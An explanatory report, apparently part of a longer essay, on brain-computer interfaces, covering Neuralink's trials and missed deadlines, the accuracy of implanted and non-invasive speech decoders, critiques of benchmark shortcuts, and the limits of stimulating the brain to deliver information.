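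The FDA rejected Neuralink's first request to test the implant in people in early 2022, according to Reuters. The agency wanted to know more about the lithium battery, whether the threads might move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. It gave permission in May 2023. Publicly, the FDA said only that it "acknowledges and understands" that Neuralink had announced an approval, according to STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023). JoJo Platt, a neurotechnology strategist, told STAT that the company was "almost two decades behind" its peers in human testing.

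### The first implant and its threads

In January 2024 surgeons at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Arizona gave Neuralink's implant to Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. Musk said the first users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs. Fortune (2024) reported that he also asked people to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating faster than "a speed typist or auctioneer" and called that the goal.

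Within weeks, some of the threads had slipped out of Arbaugh's brain, and he lost control of the cursor. Neuralink disclosed the problem in May, in one paragraph of a post mostly about his progress, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Arbaugh later said that about 85% of the threads had come out, and that his brain had moved inside his skull up to three times as much as the company expected, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. An 85% loss would leave about ten of the 64 threads in place. Reuters reported that Neuralink had known about the risk from animal tests but had considered it too low to justify a redesign.

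Without operating again, Neuralink changed the software to make better use of the combined activity of many neurons. Arbaugh then had better control with about a sixth of the threads than he had with all of them before they slipped. This matters for the merging argument because the number of working electrodes wasn't what limited him, at least for moving a cursor. Thousands more electrodes might let a person convey much more, but cursor control is poor evidence for that.

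The second participant kept more of his connections, but still fewer than half. Musk estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were giving signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Channel counts in company announcements refer to the number implanted, which can be much higher than the number that work.

### From three participants to more than thirty

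Chrissy Newton, a publicist and podcast host, wrote on the news site The Debrief that Neuralink had hoped to reach ten participants by the end of 2024. It had three by February 2025, when The Debrief (2025) reported that they had used their implants for a combined total of more than 4,900 hours. Recruitment then sped up, and there were 21 participants by 28 January 2026. On 25 November 2026 the company put the total at "30+". So 18 people joined in the year to January, and at least nine in the next ten months. Unless "30+" understates the total by a lot, recruitment slowed in 2026.

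Neuralink also has trials abroad. Canada's regulator approved one in November 2024 and Britain's approved one in July 2025, and the company has a site in Abu Dhabi, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a running file on the company's announcements. The British trial is another early feasibility study, at two hospital trusts in London and Newcastle, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. One participant, the former paratrooper Jon Noble, wrote after 100 days that he could no longer imagine life without the implant, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026).

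In June 2026 Neuralink reported inserting threads through the intact dura, the membrane around the brain that surgeons had previously cut open to reach the cortex. Leaving it closed should shorten the operation and reduce the risk of fluid leaks. That would help patients and matter even more to Neuralink, which wants robots to do the surgery in large numbers.

The fullest account of results is the company's own, a January 2026 post called "Two Years of Telepathy" (Telepathy is the product's name). Tesla Mag summarises its main figures:

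- Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several participants reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.
- By linking ten letters to ten imagined finger movements, participants typed up to 40 words a minute.
- After changes that followed Arbaugh's retraction, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.
- Nobody had a serious adverse event related to the device.

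Outside researchers have not checked these figures. The safety claim also covers only serious adverse events, a narrow category. Arbaugh lost control of his cursor when the threads slipped, and the company evidently didn't count that as a serious adverse event, although Tu wants safety reviews to record this kind of lost function.

Neuralink submitted a paper on its first participants to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. The paper does not seem to have been published, since late November 2026 reports on the pivotal trial still rely on the company's announcement and cite no journal article. Nearly three years have passed since Arbaugh's Neuralink operation, whereas BrainGate published its first human results in *Nature* two years after Nagle's operation.

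The most useful recent advance is a reduction in recalibration time. In October 2026 Neuralink said that participants had recorded more than 50,000 hours of neural data, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Over 9,000 of those hours came from Arbaugh, the first participant, an average of more than nine a day since his operation. The company used the recordings to train models that turn noisy spikes into more stable patterns before they reach the decoder. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026), reports that some participants now recalibrate for 10 minutes a week instead of 10 minutes a day, and that the company claims a cursor record of 11.32 bits a second.

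In one experiment, engineers moved a model from participant 9 to participant 2 and left 99% of its weights unchanged. It did better than participant 2's existing decoder. A result from one pair of people doesn't show that models will transfer in general. If they do, a new user could start with most of the training already done, and each additional participant would make the system better for everyone else. That would give the company with the most hours of data a lasting advantage.

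### Speech, Grok and the pivotal trial

A separate trial, VOICE, aims to restore speech. Its second participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, received his implant in January 2026 and has spoken in a synthetic version of his own voice. The system reads signals from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords, and turns them first into speech sounds and then into words. According to Ta Nea, Neuralink acknowledges that speed and accuracy are still problems.

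In autumn 2026 Neuralink connected a VOICE participant's implant to Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. Engineers spent 72 hours building and testing features with him, according to Business Today, and he could start the AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and have it carry out tasks on his computer. The Polish technology site CHIP reports that he also phoned his wife using synthetic speech, and that the system can now detect when he wants to speak, so he no longer has to press a physical button. That helps someone whose muscles are failing. But Neuralink has tried these prototypes with only one person, and has published no figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability.

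This is the first of the four arrangements called merging, a faster command channel, though "faster" overstates it, since anyone who can talk can already give Grok instructions aloud. The implant restores a way of using the AI that the patient had lost to illness. Synchron did this before Neuralink, announcing a chat feature powered by OpenAI in July 2024, according to its own list of milestones.

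The LINK trial will test whether people with severe paralysis from ALS can control digital devices with the implant, and how that affects their independence. It will also follow long-term safety at several centres, according to Mynet's *FDA'dan Neuralink'e onay çıktı! Düşünceyle cihaz kontrolünde önemli adım*. Neuralink calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. The company didn't give the number of participants or an end date in its announcement, and success would not automatically allow it to sell the device (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

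A lack of money is unlikely to slow Neuralink down. It raised $650 million in June 2025 at a valuation of about $9 billion. By summer 2026, private share sales valued it at up to $42 billion, according to Infobae, compared with nearly $1 billion for Synchron after its last funding round. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) named Neuralink the leader in funding and media attention but judged it far behind earlier entrants.

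### Promises and dates

Musk and Neuralink have set many deadlines. Two of the 2024 targets below come from weaker sources than the others. Newton reported the company's goal of ten participants, and the figure of 1,000 implants comes from *Neuralink in 2026*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor that describes it as an optimistic target. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports the January 2026 promise.

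| Date | Promise | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A product on the market in about four years | Nothing on sale |
| 2017 | Available to people with no disability in 8 to 10 years | No trial takes healthy people, and the window closes in 2027 |
| July 2019 | A first human patient by the end of 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| November 2022 | Human trials in about six months | FDA permission after six months, first implant after fourteen |
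| 2024 | Ten participants by the end of the year | Three by then |
| 2024 | More than 1,000 implants achievable in 2026 | "30+" in total since 2024 |
| January 2026 | An implant with three times the capability, later in the year | Coverage of the new trial still describes the N1 |

The FDA's permission in 2023 was the only milestone that came on schedule. Reaching the first patient took about three times as long as Musk had forecast in 2019. If the promised upgrade triples the number of channels, the human device would have roughly as many as the 2019 rat system.

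Given these delays, anyone who relies on Musk's dates to argue that merging will arrive before superhuman AI should allow for a wide margin. The delays don't show that the technology is a failure. Medical devices are often late, and Neuralink went from no human participants to more than thirty in under three years, which is difficult.

### Patients and the AI aim

Nearly all the work so far has been for patients, and it has helped some of them considerably. Bradford Smith, the first participant with ALS, previously typed with an eye tracker that worked best in dark rooms. With the implant he can communicate outdoors and in bright light, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*. Tesla Mag mentions a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and Nick, who has fed himself with a robotic arm.

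Neuralink's contribution has been mostly engineering. Twenty years ago, Nagle could move a cursor, read email and play games with his brain signals, but he needed a cable through his scalp and a technician nearby. Neuralink's participants do much the same things faster, without a cable, for most of the day in their own homes. This greatly improves their lives but is a much smaller step towards merging minds with machines.

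Some of this work could carry over to the goal of merging with AI. The robot, the wireless electronics and the models trained on neural data would all be useful in a device for healthy people. Contrary Research says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, and Paradromics lists "direct AI interaction" among the things its platform should eventually support. Neither company has tested whether an implant lets a healthy person do anything with an AI that they couldn't do by typing or speaking.

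Healthy people would also have to accept risks that someone who can't move or speak sees quite differently. According to Clinical Trials Finder, VOICE excludes people with poorly controlled seizures or diabetes, weakened immune systems, severe obesity or a psychiatric disorder, and anyone who needs MRI scans for an ongoing condition. Participants must also have a stable caregiver.

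## How well can words be decoded from brain activity?

Most people talk to an AI in words, so a device that turns brain activity into words is closer to the fast link that advocates of merging describe than one that moves a cursor. The best implant lets a man with ALS copy sentences from a screen, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with fewer than one word in a hundred wrong. Decoders that work from outside the skull do far worse, and some of their reported progress depended very little on brain activity.

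An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the person was doing. In attempted speech, someone tries to speak with muscles that no longer respond properly. In inner speech, the person says words only in their mind. Many studies instead decode heard speech, in which a volunteer listens to an audiobook and the decoder identifies the words they heard. Heard speech is easier to study because researchers know exactly when each word occurred. But a listener isn't trying to say anything, so decoding heard speech doesn't yet give anyone a way to communicate.

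### From spikes to a sentence

Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who uses BrainGate's arrays at home, has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how his system turns the signals from these electrodes into words.

Every 20 milliseconds, the software measures how often each electrode's voltage crossed a threshold and how much power the fast part of its signal carried. These two numbers per electrode make 512 in total. Because the signals drift, the software also rescales the numbers against those recorded during his most recent sentences.

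A neural network turns these numbers into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The word "hot" has three phonemes, written HH, AA and T. Every 80 milliseconds the network outputs 41 probabilities, one for each of 39 English phonemes, one for silence and one for a "blank" that means no new sound.

Training this network is awkward. Harrell can't speak clearly, so no sound recording shows when he attempted each phoneme, and researchers know only which sentence he was trying to say. They therefore use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which accepts any timing that puts the right sounds in the right order. The software merges repeats and deletes blanks, so "HH HH blank AA T" and "HH AA AA blank T" both count as "hot". Training minimises

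loss = −log Σ P(timing | brain signals)

where the sum covers every timing that produces the right sentence.

The last step is to find words that fit the sounds. Many strings of words would fit a noisy run of phonemes about equally well, so the software also considers how likely each sentence is in English. In simplified form, it looks for the sentence with the highest

score = log P(sounds | brain signals) + λ log P(sentence)

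Here P(sounds | brain signals) measures how well the sentence matches the network's output, P(sentence) comes from a language model, and λ sets the weight given to the language model. While Harrell is speaking, a simple language model based on how common short runs of words are updates a draft on the screen about 0.2 seconds behind him. When he stops, a large language model re-ranks the best candidates, and the final version typically appears within two seconds. A synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the disease can then read it aloud.

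### How a language model repairs a sentence, and how it can change one

One sentence that Harrell marked as exactly right was "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". Some invented numbers show how a language model might correct an error in a sentence like this. Suppose the signals for the last vowel are unclear and fit "hut" twice as well as "hot". If "I am getting hot" is a thousand times as common in English as "I am getting hut", and the two kinds of evidence count equally, the odds are 500 to 1 in favour of "hot", so the user sees the right word.

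Suppose that dry air has irritated someone's throat, and they try to say "can you turn off the air conditioning I am getting hoarse". Noise hides most of the last word, so the language model fills in "hot", the most likely ending. People who say they are getting hot want the air conditioning on perhaps fifty times as often as they want it off. Even if the brain signals favour "off" by four to one, "on" is still more than twelve times as likely overall, so the decoder produces a fluent request for the opposite of what the person wanted.

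Decoding errors can be easy to spot, as when Harrell rejected an output that included "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". A plausible sentence with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because only the speaker knows it is wrong. Harrell can check and correct the text before he uses it, but he would lose that chance if an AI agent acted on the words as soon as they appeared.

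Decoding appears much less accurate without a language model. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on recordings from a participant with ALS who had a brain implant, and used no outside language model. The decoder got 23.8% of characters wrong, often because it misplaced the gaps between words.

### Speech implants since 2021

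The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words intended

In the hoarse-throat example, the system replaces two words out of eleven, so the error rate is 18%. Swapping "off" for "on" counts the same as swapping "a" for "the", which is one reason the error rate can make a decoder look better than it is.

In 2021 David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used electrodes on the surface of the brain to decode sentences from a man who had lost his speech after a brainstem stroke. He tried to say words from a list of 50. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, gives a median speed of 15.2 words a minute and an error rate of 25.6%. The team tested only 50 sentences, but showed that attempted speech could be turned into text for someone who could not say the words aloud.

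Two years later, Francis Willett's team at Stanford put four arrays into the cortex of a woman with ALS and expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words. She reached 62 words a minute, about four times as fast as the man in the 2021 study, with 23.8% of words wrong. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rate was 9.1%.

Harrell received his arrays in 2023. His group's earlier report, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, found that after 30 minutes of training data the system decoded 99.6% of words correctly with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, after another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Further training raised accuracy to 97.5%, which the system sustained beyond eight months after the surgery. Harrell spoke at about 32 words a minute, more slowly than the Stanford participant, and the easier pace may explain part of the improvement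 in accuracy.

Text slows conversation because the listener has to wait for a finished sentence. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues decoded speech in 80-millisecond steps from electrodes on the surface of a paralysed woman's brain, and produced sound while she was still silently trying to speak. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), another review, she reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The first sound came about 1.1 seconds after the system detected an attempt to speak. But the test sentences had appeared an average of about seven times each in the training data, so the result shows much less about how well she could say something new.

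The Davis group has also turned Harrell's signals directly into a voice, without producing text first. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports that listeners misunderstood about 5% of words from the latest version, described in a 2026 preprint. But the researchers ran that test on recordings, not while Harrell was talking through the system. Sound could carry tone and emphasis that text leaves out. In a separate experiment with two participants, a decoder distinguished mouthing, whispering, normal speech and loud speech with 94% accuracy.

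Inner speech is harder to decode than attempted speech. Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Cell* in 2025 that they had decoded imagined sentences in real time from arrays in the motor cortex, using a 125,000-word vocabulary, with up to 74% accuracy. Even at best, about a quarter of the words were wrong. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that imagined speech produces weaker and more variable signals, and may need its own decoding targets and training. Inner speech appeals to patients because it takes less effort, but decoding it raises privacy questions, since people also talk to themselves without wanting anyone to know.

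### Two years at home

The strongest evidence that a speech implant can work outside the laboratory comes from Harrell's daily life. He used his system for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, mostly without a researcher present, and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand him. He also kept a full-time job. In UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, he says the device lets him communicate more naturally than any other technology he has tried.

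The published accuracy figures need some unpacking. Card and colleagues report 99.2% word accuracy, but that is for sentences that Harrell read from a screen and tried to say aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he moved his face without using his voice, which he found less tiring, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. (This isn't inner speech, since his muscles still moved.)

In ordinary use there was no script to check against, so the participant rated the sentences himself. He rated 53.3% as completely correct and fixed another 12.9% by hand. He called 26.1% "mostly correct", meaning that at least about two thirds of the words were right. The headline figure of 92% "at least mostly correct" combines these three groups, so it includes many sentences with several mistakes. However, his standards were strict, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a "completely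 correct" rating less likely.

Much of the progress came from frequent retraining and stable signals. The decoder kept retraining in the background on sentences Harrell had confirmed, so he rarely had to stop and recalibrate. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes 19 months after the operation. The main limits are practical. The wires pass through his skin, a care partner needs about 20 minutes to set up the equipment each day, and the computers sit on a cart too bulky to leave the house. These results also come from one person, and nobody yet knows how many others would do as well.

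### Better algorithms or better electrodes?

The drop in errors from 23.8% in 2023 to under 1% in 2026 could have come from better recordings or better software. One way to tell is to test different algorithms on the same recordings, as Willett, Li and colleagues did in the public competition described in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024). They released recordings from the Stanford participant and held back 1,200 sentences for testing. According to *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025), the dataset has 10,850 attempted sentences, recorded through two 64-channel arrays.

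The organisers' decoder got 9.7% of words wrong, and the winning entry got 5.8%. The winners first trained their network to recognise transitions between sounds, because the signal for a "d" depends partly on the sound before it. With one network and the usual language models, that brought the error rate to about 8.1%. They then trained ten networks separately and used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 to merge the sentences the networks produced. Over half of the total gain came from this last stage. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) reports that later leading entries combined more decoders, including one that used 29.

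This kind of progress meant that more of the participant's intended words came out right, but it is weak evidence that systems are reading the brain more precisely. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) cites evidence that much of the improvement on this benchmark came from language modelling rather than from extracting more from the neural signal. In *Decoding the decoder* (2026), researchers cut the phoneme error rate from 17.4% to 14.3%, but their best word error rate was 19.4%, worse than that of an older system with a stronger language stage. Until one competition team fine-tuned its language model, the model added introductory remarks and invented text, sometimes raising the error rate above its starting point.

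The effect of better electrodes is harder to isolate. Harrell had four arrays in speech areas, while the benchmark used only two from the Stanford participant, so his decoder had twice as many channels. But the two people also differed in their degree of paralysis, and Harrell spoke more slowly. Changes in his own results are more informative. With the same electrodes, his error rate on copied sentences fell from 2.5% to 0.8% as his team collected more data and replaced the network with a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The team didn't formally compare the two networks, so it can't say how much each change contributed.

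Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, thinks hardware is now the limit. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, he distinguishes systems that have enough information but a poor model from systems that lack the information altogether. AI can sharpen a blurry photograph of a stop sign because it has learned from other images what stop signs look like. If the sign shows live traffic news, the AI can only make the news up. He puts electrodes in blood vessels and on the brain's surface in the second group, comparing them to microphones in a stadium's car park, which pick up the roar of the crowd but can't reveal what anyone is saying, however many are added.

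Angle has an interest in this conclusion because Paradromics is developing an implant of the kind he favours. He is right that software can't recover what a sensor never recorded, and his warning that a weak device leaves AI to write most of the message matches the air-conditioning example. But he also says that if a better model gets better results from the same data, the model was limiting the system. By that test, the benchmark and Harrell's later results show that software was still a large part of the problem for intracortical speech decoders. His case is much stronger for simpler devices. He also cites a data rate of more than 200 bits a second from his company's implant in the auditory cortex of sheep, but that is the company's own figure and doesn't show how well a person could speak through the device.

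### From outside the skull

Non-invasive decoding avoids surgery, which might decide whether healthy people would use it at all. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known fMRI result in 2023. They recorded volunteers' brain activity during many hours of listening to stories, then used a language model to propose wordings and kept the ones whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder's version was that she had not even started to learn to drive.

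Text decoded from fMRI gets the meaning roughly right but almost none of the words. Khajehnejad and colleagues consider fMRI unsuitable for fast communication because it recovers only the gist and depends on long stretches of data and strong language models. Blood flow also lags behind brain activity, so someone speaking at 150 words a minute says another 10 to 15 words before the signal peaks.

MEG is fast enough to follow speech. A team at Meta used it in Brain2Qwerty, a system that decodes sentences from the brain activity of healthy volunteers as they type what they have just memorised. The preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), tested 35 people, and the character error rate for the best participant was 19%. The Decoder reports that the averages in the published version were 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG. This gap is the clearest evidence that a cheap EEG cap can't simply replace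 a scanner.

A second version followed in June 2026. Nine people each typed for 10 hours, producing 22,000 sentences, and the average word error rate was 39%, according to *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). That is a large step, but the method relies on people moving their fingers, which the patients who most need such a device can't do. People with paralysis still produce signals in the motor cortex when they attempt a movement, so the method might transfer to them, but nobody has shown that yet.

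Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says the system can decode sentences in real time, whereas The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it can't and that it needs a scanner the size of a room. The Decoder reports that the team hopes to use portable sensors that work at room temperature, and that using half as many sensors gave almost the same performance.

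### When the decoder doesn't need the brain

Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could decode individual words from MEG and EEG recordings of people listening or reading. They cut out a three-second window of brain activity starting at each word and gave a neural network all the windows in a sentence together. Processing the windows together improved accuracy by about 50% on average compared with processing each one alone. Other groups adopted the method.

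*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found a flaw in it. Several words fit into three seconds of speech, so the windows for neighbouring words overlap. By lining up the shared signal, the network can work out how much time passed between the start of one word and the start of the next, which is roughly the length of the first word. That length alone rules out many candidates, because a word like "the" takes much less time to say than "yesterday".

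They tested how much this mattered on a man or woman who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, asking the decoder to choose among the 50 commonest words:

| What the network received | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, all windows together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with no brain data, all windows together | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each window alone | 9.5% |

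Random guessing would get 2% right. So the brain recordings do contain information about words, but nearly all of the gain from processing whole sentences at once came from timing. The pattern held in 32 more people and in other datasets. In d'Ascoli's own study, only two of nine datasets gave every word the same amount of time, and those were the two where processing the words together hadn't helped. d'Ascoli checked a draft of the critique. Brain2Qwerty might have had a similar problem with the time between keystrokes, but Jayalath and Parker Jones found that timing explained little of the first version's performance, and the second version doesn't use windows of this kind.

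They then built a simpler decoder that handles each word separately. Given five recordings of the same word and a language model, it had a word error rate of 36.6% on 100 short sentences a patient might need, such as requests for water. The error rate was 74.3% with the brain signal alone and 73.8% with the language model alone, so each supplied information the other lacked. When the researchers replaced the brain data with noise, the error rate rose to 97.1%. This is a much better result than the original method gave under the same conditions.

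The decoder still isn't a communication device. The words came from one listener's recordings, and the researchers combined them into sentences the listener never heard. The vocabulary had 92 words, and the decoder was given each word's start time and the number of words. The result also depended on telling the language model that the sentences came from a patient. With a generic prompt, the error rate was 55.2%.

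A bigger vocabulary lets the language model add more content that wasn't in the original. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), a listener heard a Sherlock Holmes passage in which a man notices something scratching at the door of his house at night. The decoded text mentioned a house and a door, then a father, a son and three years of employment. Of the passages the paper compares, this one scored best.

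Claims about decoding words from EEG have held up worst. Several groups reported turning EEG into open-ended text, but their tests often gave the program the correct previous words while it guessed the next one, which makes guessing much easier. Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found in 2024 that such models could score about as well on random noise as on EEG. Khajehnejad and colleagues still describe these claims as disputed, and add that some models may have memorised the text. A noise test is easy to run, and a non-invasive result that hasn't passed one deserves little weight.

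The table compares the main results. The error rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ so much.

| Study | Recording | What the person did | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2021 | Electrodes on the brain | Attempted speech | 50 | 25.6% |
| Stanford, 2023 | Intracortical | Attempted speech | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Davis, 2024 | Intracortical | Attempted speech | 125,000 | 2.5% |
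| Stanford, 2025 | Intracortical | Inner speech | 125,000 | 26% at best |
| Davis, 2026 | Intracortical | Attempted speech, aloud or silent | 125,000 | 0.8% aloud, 3.5% silent |
| Austin, 2023 | fMRI | Listened to stories | Open | Recovers gist, few exact words |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, 2026 | MEG | Typed | Open | 39% |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026 | MEG | Listened to speech | 92 | 36.6% with five recordings per word |

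### Betting on more data

Implant decoders improved as researchers collected more data from each person, and some groups expect the same for decoders that record from outside the skull. LibriBrain100, released in 2026, contains about 100 hours of MEG, most of it from the one listener in the timing tests. MEG-XL, also from 2026, first trains a network on long stretches of MEG so that it needs less data from each new person. But in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) scored MEG-XL at 0.3% on an information scale where Harrell's 2024 system scored 93.7%, though they ran it on an especially hard dataset with little data per person.

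Conduit, a start-up, wants to go far beyond this. It uses non-invasive sensors to record people's brain activity while they do things such as writing, and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. Bashkansky, a researcher who joined the company in July, says in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that it needs orders of magnitude more data than any university has collected. Relative to LibriBrain100, that would mean at least 10,000 hours. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI systems by thinking.

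Her evidence is that the model's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of accuracy. Accuracy here means how close the predicted meaning is to the real one, which doesn't show how many words a user would get right. The post doesn't give the dataset size and is vague about the hardware, and nobody outside the company has checked the trend.

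Bashkansky accepts that decoding will stay noisy. She compares it to satellite navigation, which combines an imprecise position with a map, and expects a language model to serve as the map. In her account of a working day in 2027, she has auto-send switched on. She looks at some charts, feels confused by the labels, and the system sends an AI agent a polite request to relabel them, which she never puts into words. This could be convenient, but most of the instruction would come from the model's guess about what someone in her position would want, which is the air-conditioning problem on a larger scale.

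### Betting on ultrasound

Two start-ups think a different kind of sensor will do better. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, says it wants to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by ultrasound. So far it has described this aim and hired people to pursue it, but it has not publicly reported decoding words from anyone.

Bridge Neurotech, which announced in October 2026 that it had raised $13.5 million, plans a wearable device that uses functional ultrasound to image the brain's blood flow through the skull and AI models to decode the images. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants and later led work on a miniature ultrasound scanner for the brain, according to *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant* (Constantin, 2026). The company will license ultrasound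 chips from Butterfly Network, which makes handheld scanners. It is recruiting healthy adults and people who have a plastic implant in place of part of the skull for its first human study, in which participants will do simple tasks.

Including people with plastic implants makes sense, since Soloukey and colleagues also imaged through plastic to avoid the skull. Bridge has not yet shown that its device works as well through intact bone.

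Even if it did, functional ultrasound would still have the same delay as fMRI, so several seconds of speech would blur together in each image. It might recover the topic of a thought or a choice between a few options, but following speech word by word would require a different signal. The molecules that Merge Labs has in mind might provide one if they could make neurons' electrical activity visible to ultrasound, but the company would first have to get them into people's brains safely.

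## How well can devices put information into the brain?

A decoder carries information only from the brain to a machine. That is enough to send commands faster, but an AI that felt like part of the self would also have to put thoughts into the brain, which is much harder. Existing devices can make people hear speech, feel a touch on a paralysed hand or see spots of light. No device has delivered a sentence, a concept or a skill directly to the cortex.

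Changing brain activity is easier than putting information into the brain. Deep brain stimulation sends steady pulses to structures far below the cortex. It eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease and has changed some patients' personalities, but the pulses don't encode information.

### Four ways to make neurons fire

Most devices use electric current. A short pulse from a nearby electrode can push a neuron's membrane voltage past the threshold at which it fires. In 1968 Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma measured how much current it took to fire cells in the motor cortex of cats. The current rose with the square of the distance:

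I = K r²

Here I is the current, r is the distance to the cell, and K averaged about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre. A pulse of 50 microamps, well within the range used in people, would therefore reach about 0.2 mm. At 67,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius holds about 2,200 neurons. Not all of them would fire, because K varies a lot from cell to cell. But a pulse also sets off some neurons much further away whose fibres pass the electrode, because fibres are easier to excite than cell bodies.

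Light can be more selective than electrical current. In optogenetics, a harmless virus carries a gene into neurons, which then make a protein that lets charged particles through the membrane when light hits it. Researchers can restrict the gene to one type of neuron, which they can't do with current. But the person needs gene therapy, and the light source has to be close to the cells because brain tissue scatters light. In the best-known human result, reported in 2021 by José-Alain Sahel and colleagues, a blind man who had this treatment in his eye could find objects on a table while wearing goggles that projected light onto his retina.

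Magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and drives a current in the cortex. The pulse affects a patch roughly a centimetre wide, which contains millions of neurons. Focused ultrasound, which Merge Labs hopes to use, reaches deeper and can affect a spot a few millimetres across. Researchers are still working out how sound waves change a neuron's activity, and so far they have mostly used ultrasound to raise or lower the activity of a whole region.

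### Why writing is coarser than reading

Recording electrodes also pick up several neurons at once, but software can separate the signals afterwards or learn to work with the mixture. Software can't separate the effects of a pulse once it has been delivered. The pulse excites whatever is nearby, including neurons that activate others and neurons that silence them, which would normally fire at different moments.

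Engineers also have to know what signals to send, and each region has its own code. In the inner ear, position corresponds to pitch. In the first visual area of the cortex, it corresponds to a place in the field of view, and in the touch area, it corresponds to a patch of skin. These maps let an engineer guess what an electrode will do before switching it on. Nobody has found a comparable map for ideas. In the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events, neighbouring neurons often respond to unrelated things.

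### Hearing through about twenty electrodes

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for writing to the nervous system, with more than a million implanted. A processor splits sound into frequency bands, and the loudness of each band sets the strength of the pulses on one electrode in the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear. An implant has 12 to 22 electrodes, while a healthy cochlea has about 3,500 cells that pass sound on to the nerve.

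Cochlear implants can convey speech with few channels because speech remains understandable after losing most of its detail. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues kept only the changes in loudness within a few frequency bands and replaced everything else with noise. Listeners with normal hearing understood nearly all the words with three or four bands. In 2001 Lendra Friesen and colleagues found that implant users stopped improving after about seven to ten channels, because current from neighbouring electrodes overlaps. Hearing music well or following speech in a crowded room requires much finer detail, and many users struggle with both.

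The listener's knowledge of the language plays the same role as the language model in a speech decoder, so the implant only has to supply enough clues for the brain to work out the words. This is good evidence that a narrow channel can carry rich meaning, but the meaning still arrives as sound, and someone with healthy ears could get the same from an earpiece.

### Reading with 378 pixels

PRIMA, a retinal implant from Science Corporation, helps people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina. Surgeons place a chip 2 mm wide under the damaged area. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns this light into a small current that excites surviving retinal cells, which process the signal and send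 it through the optic nerve.

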